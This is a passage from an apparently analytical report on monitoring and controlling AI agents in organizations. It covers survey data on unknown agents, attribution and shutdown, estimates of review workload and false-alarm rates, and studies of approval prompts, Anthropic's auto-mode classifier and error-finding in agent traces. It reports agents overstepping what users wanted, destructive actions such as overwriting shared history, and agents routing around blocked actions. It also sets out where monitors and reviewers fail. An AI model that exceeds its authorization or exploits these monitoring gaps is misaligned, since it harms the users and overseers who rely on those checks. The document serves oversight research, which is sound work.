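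Respondents cannot report agents that nobody has discovered, so the 82% is a minimum for the share of organizations in the sample that had an unknown agent during the year. This assumes that respondents answered accurately and meant similar things by "agent". The second assumption is doubtful. In the Strata survey, 58% of organizations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the Alliance saw signs of confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. One respondent might count a scheduled script that uses a language model to summarize sales figures as an agent, while another might consider it an ordinary program.

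Only 21% of organizations in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). If a retailer built an agent for a holiday sale and then forgot about it, the agent could still have a working key to the payment system months later, and nobody would be reviewing its logs.

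### Attribution of agents' actions

Organizations often let agents act under someone else's identity. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that, in the Aembit survey, agents used shared service accounts in 43% of organizations and a human user's identity in 31%. In 52%, they used workload identities, which belong to a piece of software. Help Net Security adds that 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organizations used several methods.

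These practices make plausible the survey's headline result, that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do. But Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the 68% as those who could not "very clearly" tell them apart. If the survey also offered an answer such as "somewhat clearly", the 68% would include people who chose it. A retailer that could identify its agent's refunds most of the time might then be part of the 68%.

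The Strata survey also set a high standard, and 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments. An organization that could do this for its payment and mail systems but not for one old database would not qualify. In the same survey, 84% doubted that they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behavior or access. They had to imagine the audit, however, and a strict auditor would fail many more organizations than a lenient one.

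Responsibility for agents is also divided. In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents said the security team mainly managed agents' identities and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. When asked who is responsible if an agent does something unintended, 15% were unsure. That uncertainty could delay the response to a mistake, even if an analyst spots it quickly.

Many organizations rely on review after the fact. In the Aembit survey, 39% controlled agents' sensitive or high-impact actions with logging and monitoring after the action, while 32% used checks while the agent was running. In the Token survey, 59% said their monitoring was mostly periodic. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required a person's approval, 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Periodic checks may be enough for low-risk tasks, which 53% of organizations let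 agents do alone while people reviewed riskier ones.

### Incidents and shutting agents down

Estimates of how many organizations have had an incident with an agent vary widely. The Token survey puts the figure at 65% for the past year. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the agent security company Zenity, puts it at 47% (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). The two surveys were released five days apart in April. The Token survey refers to "AI agent-related incidents" and the Zenity survey to security incidents involving an agent, so an agent that deleted a report by mistake might count only in the first.

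Another result suggests that respondents used their own narrow definition of an incident. In the Token survey, every organization that reported an incident said it materially affected the business, most often through exposed data (61%), disrupted operations (43%) or financial loss (35%). In ordinary security work, staff catch many incidents before they do damage. Either respondents remembered only harmful incidents, or the questionnaire made harmless ones difficult to report. There could be more errors than the survey suggests, and a much smaller share of them could cause harm.

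Figures on shutting agents down conflict even more. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), a September post by the market research company's director of content marketing, reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent and 60% lack basic controls for containing agents. The post gives no sample size, survey date or question wording, and its purpose is to promote IDC's research service. These numbers are weak evidence until readers can check them against the original survey.

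In the Aembit survey, by contrast, only a small portion of organizations had no way to revoke an agent's access. The most common methods were disabling the agent's identity or cancelling its access tokens (49%) and shutting down the computing environment where it ran (42%), while 33% could change the agent's access rules in real time.

Both results could be accurate, because an organization may have a way to shut down an agent but be unable to use it in practice. Suppose the retailer's agent, website and accounting software all use the same payment key. The retailer can stop the agent by cancelling that key, but doing so also stops refunds through the website and cuts off the accounting software. One respondent might report this as a working method, while another might say they could not shut the agent down. This problem may be common, since 43% of organizations use shared service accounts.

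### Why figures for "visibility" differ

The share of organizations that appear to have visibility into their agents ranges from about a fifth to two thirds, depending on the survey. Much of the difference comes from what respondents were asked to report.

| Share of organizations | What respondents reported | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | A real-time registry of agents | Strata Identity |
| 28% | Reliable tracing of agents' actions in all environments | Strata Identity |
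| 32% | Very clear distinction between agents' and people's actions | Aembit |
| 68% | High confidence in their visibility into agents | Token Security |

The three lower figures refer to specific abilities, while the highest refers to a general belief, so a company could truthfully answer the four questions differently. If the retailer knows which agents its teams use, it might report high visibility even if it lacks a registry and cannot tell Maria's refunds from the agent's. The narrower questions are more useful for attribution because an investigator needs to trace a particular refund.

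The 68% figure is also easy to misread because two surveys report it for nearly opposite findings, neither of which refutes the other. In the Token survey, 68% had high confidence in their visibility, while 68% in the Aembit survey could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

Chance cannot explain the 47-percentage-point gap between the highest and lowest figures, because random samples of 228 to 418 people would have a margin of error of about 5 to 6 points. Timing probably explains little of the gap either, since the surveys took place only three or four months apart.

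The respondent's job can affect survey answers as much as the question does. A chief security officer might report good visibility because company policy requires staff to register every agent. An analyst who spent the previous week trying to identify an unlabelled account would probably answer differently. In the SANS result on hiring, leaders and practitioners differed by 27 points. If a survey mixes the two groups, its results can shift depending on how many of each it recruits.

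Sponsors influence which problems a survey measures. Aembit sells ways to give agents separate identities, and its survey measured how often agents lacked them. Token Security sells software that finds agents, and the announcement of its survey leads with unknown agents. A company that sells a remedy has little reason to ask whether a free tool, such as a spreadsheet, would work as well, or to put a reassuring result in the headline. Sponsorship does not prove that the answers are wrong, and the Alliance discloses the funding clearly.

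The people who choose to answer such surveys are also unusual. In the Aembit survey, 85% of organizations used agents in production. In the UK survey, which finished a month earlier and used a representative sample, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI of any kind. Differences between the countries or the questions do not easily explain such a wide gap. Security professionals who fill in an online questionnaire about agents probably work for larger organizations that adopted them early. Their answers are useful for describing the problems those organizations have, but not for estimating how common the same problems are among small retailers.

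## Calculations of the review workload

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many people a company would need to review its agents' work, which the surveys do not show. In a company with 2,000 employees, reading every session record could take almost 300 full-time reviewers. Reading a random sample takes only a few people but would usually miss a rare problem. Automated screening could take from less than one full-time reviewer to about 20, depending mostly on how often it raises false alarms and how long staff spend on each alert.

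### Reading every session

Suppose the retailer has grown to 2,000 employees. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Each employee starts 5 agent sessions a day.
- The agent makes 40 tool calls in each session.
- A reviewer needs 10 minutes to read a session record, or 15 seconds per tool call.
- A reviewer spends 6 hours of each working day reading.

The retailer then has 10,000 sessions a day and 400,000 tool calls, each with its own log event. Reading all the sessions takes 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours, which is a day's work for 278 reviewers, or one for every seven employees. Each employee's sessions take 50 minutes a day to review, so the company would lose time if the agent saved each employee less than that.

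The 40 tool calls are close to what Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found in about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction led to about ten actions, which makes about 40 actions in all.

Ten minutes of reading per session may be too little, though. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, or roughly 9,600 per session. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take 40 minutes, and the retailer would need about 1,100 reviewers. Handling a refund produces far less text than a programming task, so 10 minutes is more plausible for office work.

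Reviewers would also struggle to keep up with even one agent as it worked. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At 15 seconds per action, a reviewer would need two and a half minutes to read ten actions.

### Session lengths measured in 2026

Other measurements from 2026 give quite different numbers of tool calls. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent used for messages, scheduling and other general tasks. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 programming sessions by 43 developers. A later, larger count on the project's website (SyFI, *TraceLab*) gives a slightly lower average. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

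| Sessions | Average tool calls | Reviewers needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (Min and colleagues) | 22 | 154 |
| The retailer (assumed) | 40 | 278 |
| Claude Code (Min and colleagues) | 52 | 364 |
| Programming agents (SyFI) | 92 | 641 |
| Programming agents (Zhu and colleagues) | 101 | 704 |

The OpenClaw figure is probably the best guide to office work, and using it would cut the estimated workload almost in half. But 154 reviewers is still far more than any ordinary company would hire.

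Sessions also vary widely in length. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, half of the sessions had 25 tool calls or fewer, but 1% had at least 1,438. Reading one of those would take a reviewer's whole day of six hours. If the retailer's sessions followed the same pattern, about 100 a day would be that long, and reading those alone would require at least 100 reviewers. A company that planned its staffing around a typical session would therefore hire far too few people.

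### Random samples

If the retailer reads a random 1% of its sessions, it has 100 to read each day, which takes about three people. Each bad session has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. If there are k bad sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.99^k

| Bad sessions (k) | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 95% |

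Sampling works reasonably well for a mistake the agent keeps repeating. Suppose it makes 40 mistaken refunds a day, each for $84 and in a separate session. The sample has a 33% chance of including one on the first day and an 87% chance by the end of the fifth, when the retailer has lost $16,800. But if the agent makes all 40 refunds in one session while clearing an inbox, the chance on the first day is only 1%.

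The formula also holds only if reviewers recognize every bad session they read. If they overlook half of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 69 sessions falls from 50% to 29%.

Samples are more useful for estimating how common mistakes are. If reviewers read 2,200 sessions in a month and find nothing wrong, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.14% of its sessions are bad. That still allows for up to 14 bad sessions a day.

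### Automated screening and the base-rate problem

A program could instead check every session and send only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and the program flags 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 101 alerts, of which 100 are false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alert is real:

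P(bad | alert) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the bad sessions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies this argument to software that looks for intruders on computer systems. It concludes that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how well such software performs, and that the rate needed may be too low to achieve in some cases.

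For example, if the retailer's program flagged every bad session instead of 95% of them, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, alerts would fall to about 11 a day, and about 9% of them would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

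At 70 minutes an alert, 11 alerts a day would take about two people, and 101 would take about 20. Crowley found that a fully staffed security operations center most commonly has 2 to 10 people, so 20 is twice the upper end of that range.

A vendor's false-alarm rate implies far more false alarms if it is stated per tool call than if it is stated per session. Aegis, the program that Nian and colleagues tested, wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. At that rate, a harmless session of 40 calls would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, and the retailer would get about 4,800 flagged calls a day. To keep false alarms to 1% of sessions, the program could wrongly flag only about one call in 4,000. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. In practice they often cluster, because the same unusual but harmless task sets off the same rule repeatedly, so fewer sessions would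 be affected.

The base-rate problem is less severe when bad sessions are more common. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, the program would raise 194 alerts a day and about half would be real. Reviewers would have more alerts to check, but a much smaller share would be false.

Staff can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such policies because responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detection software useless. The retailer could investigate only when the program flags two of an employee's five sessions on the same day. If false alarms are independent, this would reduce the harmless cases from 100 a day to about two. It would almost always catch an agent that misbehaved in all five sessions, but it would miss a single bad session about 96% of the time. Waiting therefore suits small,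 repeated errors such as mistaken refunds, but not an agent that might delete a database once.

### How long an alert takes

The 70-minute figure comes from a 2025 survey of nearly 300 security leaders and practitioners by Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts (Kohgadai, 2025, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*). *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the company's next survey, with 250 respondents, found an average of about 75 minutes for a thorough investigation and a median near 45. The average is the right figure for estimating total work because it accounts for the staff time spent on a few very long investigations. However, these are respondents' own estimates, and reports of long investigations help Prophet Security sell its product.

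According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the economics of AI in security operations, there is no standard way to measure the effort an alert takes, and industry figures mostly record elapsed time, which includes time when nobody is working on the alert. The study's model assumes 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert: two to sort it, five to analyze it and three to write it up. The estimate comes from operational experience, and senior practitioners reviewed it.

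Two other studies found times well below 70 minutes. In a user study, *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found that analysts in a working security operations center took a median of 11.5 minutes, including any interruptions, to close tickets with help from an AI assistant.

| Minutes per alert | People needed at 1% false alarms | People needed at 0.1% false alarms |
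|---|---|---|
| 75 (average, 2026 survey) | 21 | 2.3 |
| 70 (2025 survey) | 20 | 2.1 |
| 45 (median, 2026 survey) | 13 | 1.4 |
| 20 (upper end of the user study) | 6 | 0.6 |
| 11.5 (median, measured tickets) | 3 | 0.3 |

None of these figures covers alerts about office agents. Reading a session takes 10 minutes in this example, and the reviewer may then have to look up an order or ask a supervisor about an approval. Twenty minutes per alert therefore seems a more reasonable guess than 70. At a 1% false alarm rate, that would require about six people.

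AI could reduce the time further. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) ran an experiment with over 140 participants, together with a company that sells AI assistance for analysts. It reported that analysts with this assistance investigated alerts 45% to 61% faster. A saving of that size would cut 70 minutes to between 27 and 39.

Six people may still be more than the retailer can spare, because the new alerts would add to existing ones. The median organization in the 2026 survey received about 100 alerts a day, so the retailer's 101 new alerts would roughly double a typical load. On average, respondents' organizations already left about 28% of their alerts uninvestigated.

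### Covering nights and weekends

These staffing figures assume that reviewers work ordinary office hours. If the retailer needs someone to respond at any time, it has to fill at least one seat for all 8,760 hours of the year. Each seat would take about 4.2 people if they worked 40 hours every week. With five weeks away for holidays, illness and training, each person works 1,880 hours a year, so each seat takes 8,760 / 1,880, or about 4.7 people.

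Shift patterns lead to a similar number. A center with a single office typically uses four 12-hour shifts, two by day and two by night, according to the technical publisher Packt. With one person on each shift, four people would average 42 hours a week, and a fifth would be needed to cover for illness.

The need for round-the-clock staffing can matter more than the number of alerts. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and 70 minutes per alert, the retailer's 11 daily alerts take about 13 hours to review, or two people's work. But keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes almost five people, even if there are no alerts. If alerts arrived at random times, that analyst would still be busy with an earlier one about half of the time a new one came in. A small company can rarely justify five salaries for this, so it would need to use an outside monitoring service or run the agent only while someone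 is at work.

### Storage and computing costs

Storage is cheap by comparison, unless the logs repeat the same text many times. At 100 kilobytes per session, the retailer's records add up to 1 gigabyte (GB) a day. Programming sessions are larger, averaging about 150,000 tokens of new text in Zhu and colleagues' data, or roughly 0.6 megabytes (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters long). But the agent's software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a log that saves each request in full would need about 50 megabytes per session.

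Amazon's logging service costs $0.50 per GB in the examples on AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* pricing page. Google Cloud charges almost the same and includes 30 days of storage. A SIEM costs more because it analyzes the data as it arrives. UnderDefense, a security company, lists the October 2026 prices for Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, as $4.30 per GB for live analysis and $0.05 per GB for a basic store that does not raise alerts. The table gives the cost of adding 30 days of records, before free allowances.

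| Records | GB per day | CloudWatch | Sentinel, live analysis | Sentinel, basic store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office sessions | 1 | $15 | $129 | $1.50 |
| Programming sessions, new text only | 6 | $90 | $774 | $9 |
| Programming sessions, full request at every step | 500 | $7,500 | $37,950 | $750 |

The largest Sentinel figure includes a discount for customers who commit to 500 GB a day. Storing the records adds little to the cost. In its examples, AWS compresses logs to a fifth of their size and charges $0.03 a month per compressed GB, so storing six months of records at 6 GB a day would cost about $6.50 a month. By contrast, if an analyst costs $10,000 a month, the 20 analysts in the earlier example would cost $200,000 a month.

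Using a language model to read every session is also affordable at this scale. The cheapest model in Zhu and colleagues' price list costs $1 per million tokens of input, so reading the retailer's 10,000 office sessions would cost about $250 a day, and the same number of programming sessions about $1,500. The model's alerts would still be subject to the base-rate problem, and a cheap model may raise more false alarms than an expensive one. Min and colleagues consider reading every session with a language model too expensive for very large collections, so their system uses simple programs to find likely problems and a cheap model to confirm them.

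### Which inputs matter most

The false-alarm rate has the largest effect on the screening workload. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% reduces the staff needed by about nine tenths, however long each alert takes to investigate. A deployer can measure this rate itself by running the program on a few thousand ordinary sessions before relying on it. The time per alert has the next largest effect, since the estimates range from 11.5 to 75 minutes.

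Every result is directly proportional to the number of sessions, and five per employee a day is a guess. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' data averaged 99 sessions each over about eight months, or fewer than one per working day, although some may not have taken part for the whole period. At one session per employee a day, reading everything would take 56 people instead of 278. Agents that start on a schedule could push the number of sessions well above five, because no employee has to start them.

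The retailer could also review only actions that it cannot undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the retailer's agents would make 3,200 irreversible calls a day, and checking each for one minute would take nine people. But almost half of Anthropic's sample was software work, where people can undo most changes. An agent that mainly sends emails and refunds would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

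The rate of bad sessions is the hardest input to find, because a company learns it only by reviewing sessions. While bad sessions remain rare, the rate has little effect on the number of alerts, but it determines how many of them flag bad sessions. The calculation also counts every bad session equally, so it doesn't show whether the one the retailer misses will be an $84 refund or a leaked customer database. It assumes that a reviewer is as careful on the 90th false alarm of the day as on the first, which can be tested only by observing real reviewers.

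## Field studies and experiments on reviewing alerts and agent records

People who review alerts or agents' requests miss much of what they should catch. In the largest experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands that a programming agent seemed to request, while an AI check stopped 89% of the same commands. AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors in session records, but they still miss some serious mistakes. Neither AI nor people can reliably tell where a long task first went wrong.

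### False alarms and benign triggers

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviews with 21 people at seven centers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and said "we still have to look at them".

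When Alahmadi and colleagues asked analysts what counted as a false positive, the analysts described two things. A false alarm reports a security event that did not happen. A benign trigger correctly reports something the rule describes, but the organization has a legitimate reason to allow it. For example, a tool may report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, which the company keeps because an old system needs it. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

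A more accurate detector would remove false alarms but not benign triggers. Suppose the retailer's SIEM flags every refund above $50 that lacks a supervisor's approval, and the head of support suspends the approval rule during a holiday sale. Every such alert during the sale would be correct, but none would need a response. To prevent them, someone would have to tell the security team about the sale. At one center in the study, analysts spent time on a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

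An engineer at an outside monitoring company said that analysts tend to pass many alerts on to the customer as a precaution. A retailer that hires such a company could therefore get back many of the alerts it paid the company to check.

The interviews explain why analysts distrust alerts, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind of alert is, because the researchers recruited participants through senior managers and relied on what analysts told them.

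### Four years of alerts at one center

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts instead. They analyzed 115.6 million alerts from a network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research center with more than 17,000 users and a nine-person security team. For the period from December 2020 to July 2022, they also sorted the alerts by cause:

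| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

Benign triggers were the largest group, as the interviews suggested, but their share was far below 99%. The unknown alerts could include attacks that the team missed.

During this period, software automatically handled about 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the address they came from. That left about 13,800 a day. If all nine people had spent eight hours every day on these alerts alone, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert, so the team could not have investigated most of them individually.

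In November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert. The first came at 3:44 a.m., when the attacker started using the server to scan other computers. There had been about 1,100 alerts by the time an analyst recognized the attack at 7:11 a.m. and cut the server off. This attack seems to account for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts in the top row of the table. A quieter attacker might have set off only a few alerts among more than 14 million.

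The center operates around the clock, but more people are available during working hours. In 20 years of incident reports, staff discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., and more often on Mondays than on any other day. One person on duty at night evidently doesn't detect attacks as well as the whole team does.

The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, even with more reviewers. Similarly, a deployer whose agent's export omits refund amounts cannot check those amounts by adding reviewers of the export.

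These findings come from one center, whose unusually open network attracts a lot of scanning from outside. A retailer's agents would produce fewer alerts and a different mix, but many of those alerts would probably still be correct and not worth anyone's time.

Analysts also make mistakes when they do look closely. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from that center and asked which ones indicated a security problem. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that an investigator who asks during an audit why someone dismissed an alert about the refund agent may not get a useful answer.

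Researchers have put a lot of work into software that reduces the number of alerts. A 2026 review, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, covers 119 publications on using AI to filter, rank, connect and explain alerts. By contrast, Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found few on whether analysts can justify their decisions.

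### Approval prompts

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Many users turn the prompts off. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study, which CFA UK quotes, found that new users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic cautions that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

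A high approval rate may mean that users are fatigued or that most requests were fine. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, barely less than the 100% approved by a user who never read anything. Both would approve more than Claude Code's users do, so those users must reject some requests for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

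Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do not accept whatever the agent shows them. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single request, so the gap does not prove that users read the requests less carefully.

To measure attention, a researcher needs requests that a careful person should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

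Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits alert fatigue, but it could also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, however, because even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may not have cared because they were not working on their own projects. Real users might be more careful with their own files.

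Each tester saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary requests, which may also have made it easier to miss. Anthropic did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so the experiment cannot show how much better people would do if, say, one request in five were dangerous.

For the retailer, an approval in the log is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor reviewed the refund. If a supervisor approves forty refunds a day by habit, every entry will comply with the $50 rule, even those for refunds the supervisor would have refused after reading the complaint.

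### AI checks in place of prompts

Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user or administrator has chosen another setting. In this mode, an AI classifier checks potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps on those plans, so a retailer on the Team plan may already depend on auto mode.

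Anthropic describes a two-stage check on an agent's actions. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same information again and reasons before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, which could contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

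In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The tradeoff was that the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

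In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, when Maria tells the retailer's agent to clear the complaints inbox, it is unclear whether she has agreed to refund everyone who complained.

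In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so adding these human reviewers to the classifier would have made almost no difference, though more attentive reviewers might have caught more.

Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

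All of these results come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they support a change that makes it more convenient to use. However, Anthropic also published the unflattering 17% figure, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

A check of this kind could save a lot of staff time because most of its false alarms don't need a person's attention. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task. It turns to a person only if it gets stuck, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a rate of 0.4%, the retailer's 400,000 daily tool calls would produce about 1,600 mistaken blocks. The retailer would need 89 people to handle them if each took an analyst 20 minutes, but most would only require the agent to make one more attempt.

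### How long session records take to read

To find an error in a session record, a reviewer has to follow the whole task rather than judge one command. TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of records for testing this ability. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 records. The records came from a research agent working on questions from the GAIA test and a programming agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults.

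Marking took an average of 30 minutes for a research record and 40 minutes for a programming record. Four rounds of checking brought the total to almost two hours per record. If each session took 30 minutes to read, the retailer would need 833 people to read its 10,000 daily sessions, three times the earlier estimate.

But the annotators also recorded each error's type, location and severity, which is more than the retailer needs to decide whether a session requires a response. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, reviewers who had an AI model's assessment took 8 to 12 minutes per record. Ten minutes per session is therefore a reasonable assumption for reviewers with this kind of help, but it is probably too short for long records without it.

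Researchers now avoid reading long records without help. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so a model first suggested where the errors might be, and annotators then checked its suggestions and could correct or discard them. A hurried reviewer at the retailer might check only the places a model had marked and miss an error elsewhere.

### Where reviewers agree and disagree

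People usually agree on whether an agent succeeded, but much less on where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. In *ATBench* (2026), three students labelled how 50 unsafe sessions had gone wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to read records of failed tasks and find the first unrepaired error that led to the failure.

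| Question for the reviewers | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the computer task? | 89–99% | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
| Did the agent complete the phone task? | 88% | *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* |
| What kind of failure was it? | 67% (with the final label) | *ATBench* |
| Which part of the agent system was responsible? | 66% | Zhang and colleagues |
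| Which step caused the failure? | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |

The last figure is much better than chance, since the records averaged 156 steps. But in 38% of pairs, the two reviewers chose steps more than 20 apart. The cause of a failure is hard to find partly because agents carry on after making a mistake. Half of the failed tasks continued for at least 48 steps after the mistake. In one, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly price as the total for two nights. It later checked the budget several times and corrected a different mistake, but kept the wrong price.

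This matters more for audits than for routine review. The retailer can refuse a mistaken refund without knowing which step caused it, but to prevent the next one, it has to know whether the order system supplied the wrong price, the agent misread it, or Maria's instructions were unclear. Two competent investigators could reach different conclusions about the cause from the same complete record.

Some studies report much higher agreement. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But both annotators started from the same AI-written draft, which may have led them to the same answers, right or wrong.

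### How well models find errors

When TRAIL appeared in 2025, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall on the strictest measure, which counts an answer as correct only if it gives both the type of error and its location. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and a different method. Its software has a model assess each step separately, rather than the whole record at once, and then looks for problems across the task, such as repeated tool calls.

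| Method | Research records | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 61.6% | 63.8% |

When the newer model had to read everything at once, it did no better than the old one, and nearly a quarter of the programming records were too long for it to read. It scored several times higher when it worked step by step. A deployer that pastes session records into a chatbot will therefore get much worse results than the model can produce.

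The 62% and 64% figures overstate performance in one respect, because Madvil and colleagues measured the share of the model's reported errors that matched real ones, not the share of all errors that it found. A reviewer that reported one error correctly and overlooked nine would score 100%. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, the company behind the method. They identify faults in TRAIL's labels, which sometimes attribute a malformed tool call to the model and sometimes to the tool, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers.

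Finding the original cause of a failure is harder. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best of six methods, running on a fairly cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24% of failed tasks. An approximate location can still save an investigator time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a method that came within five steps of the critical error 73% of the time on other benchmarks.

An AI reviewer's accuracy can also fall sharply when the agent changes. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a model trained to locate errors in agents' records. The model found the exact step in 82% of records from kinds of task it had not seen in training, but in only 49% of records from unfamiliar agent software, no better than always guessing the last step. If the retailer switched to another company's agent, it would have to test its AI reviewer again.

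### Checking against written criteria

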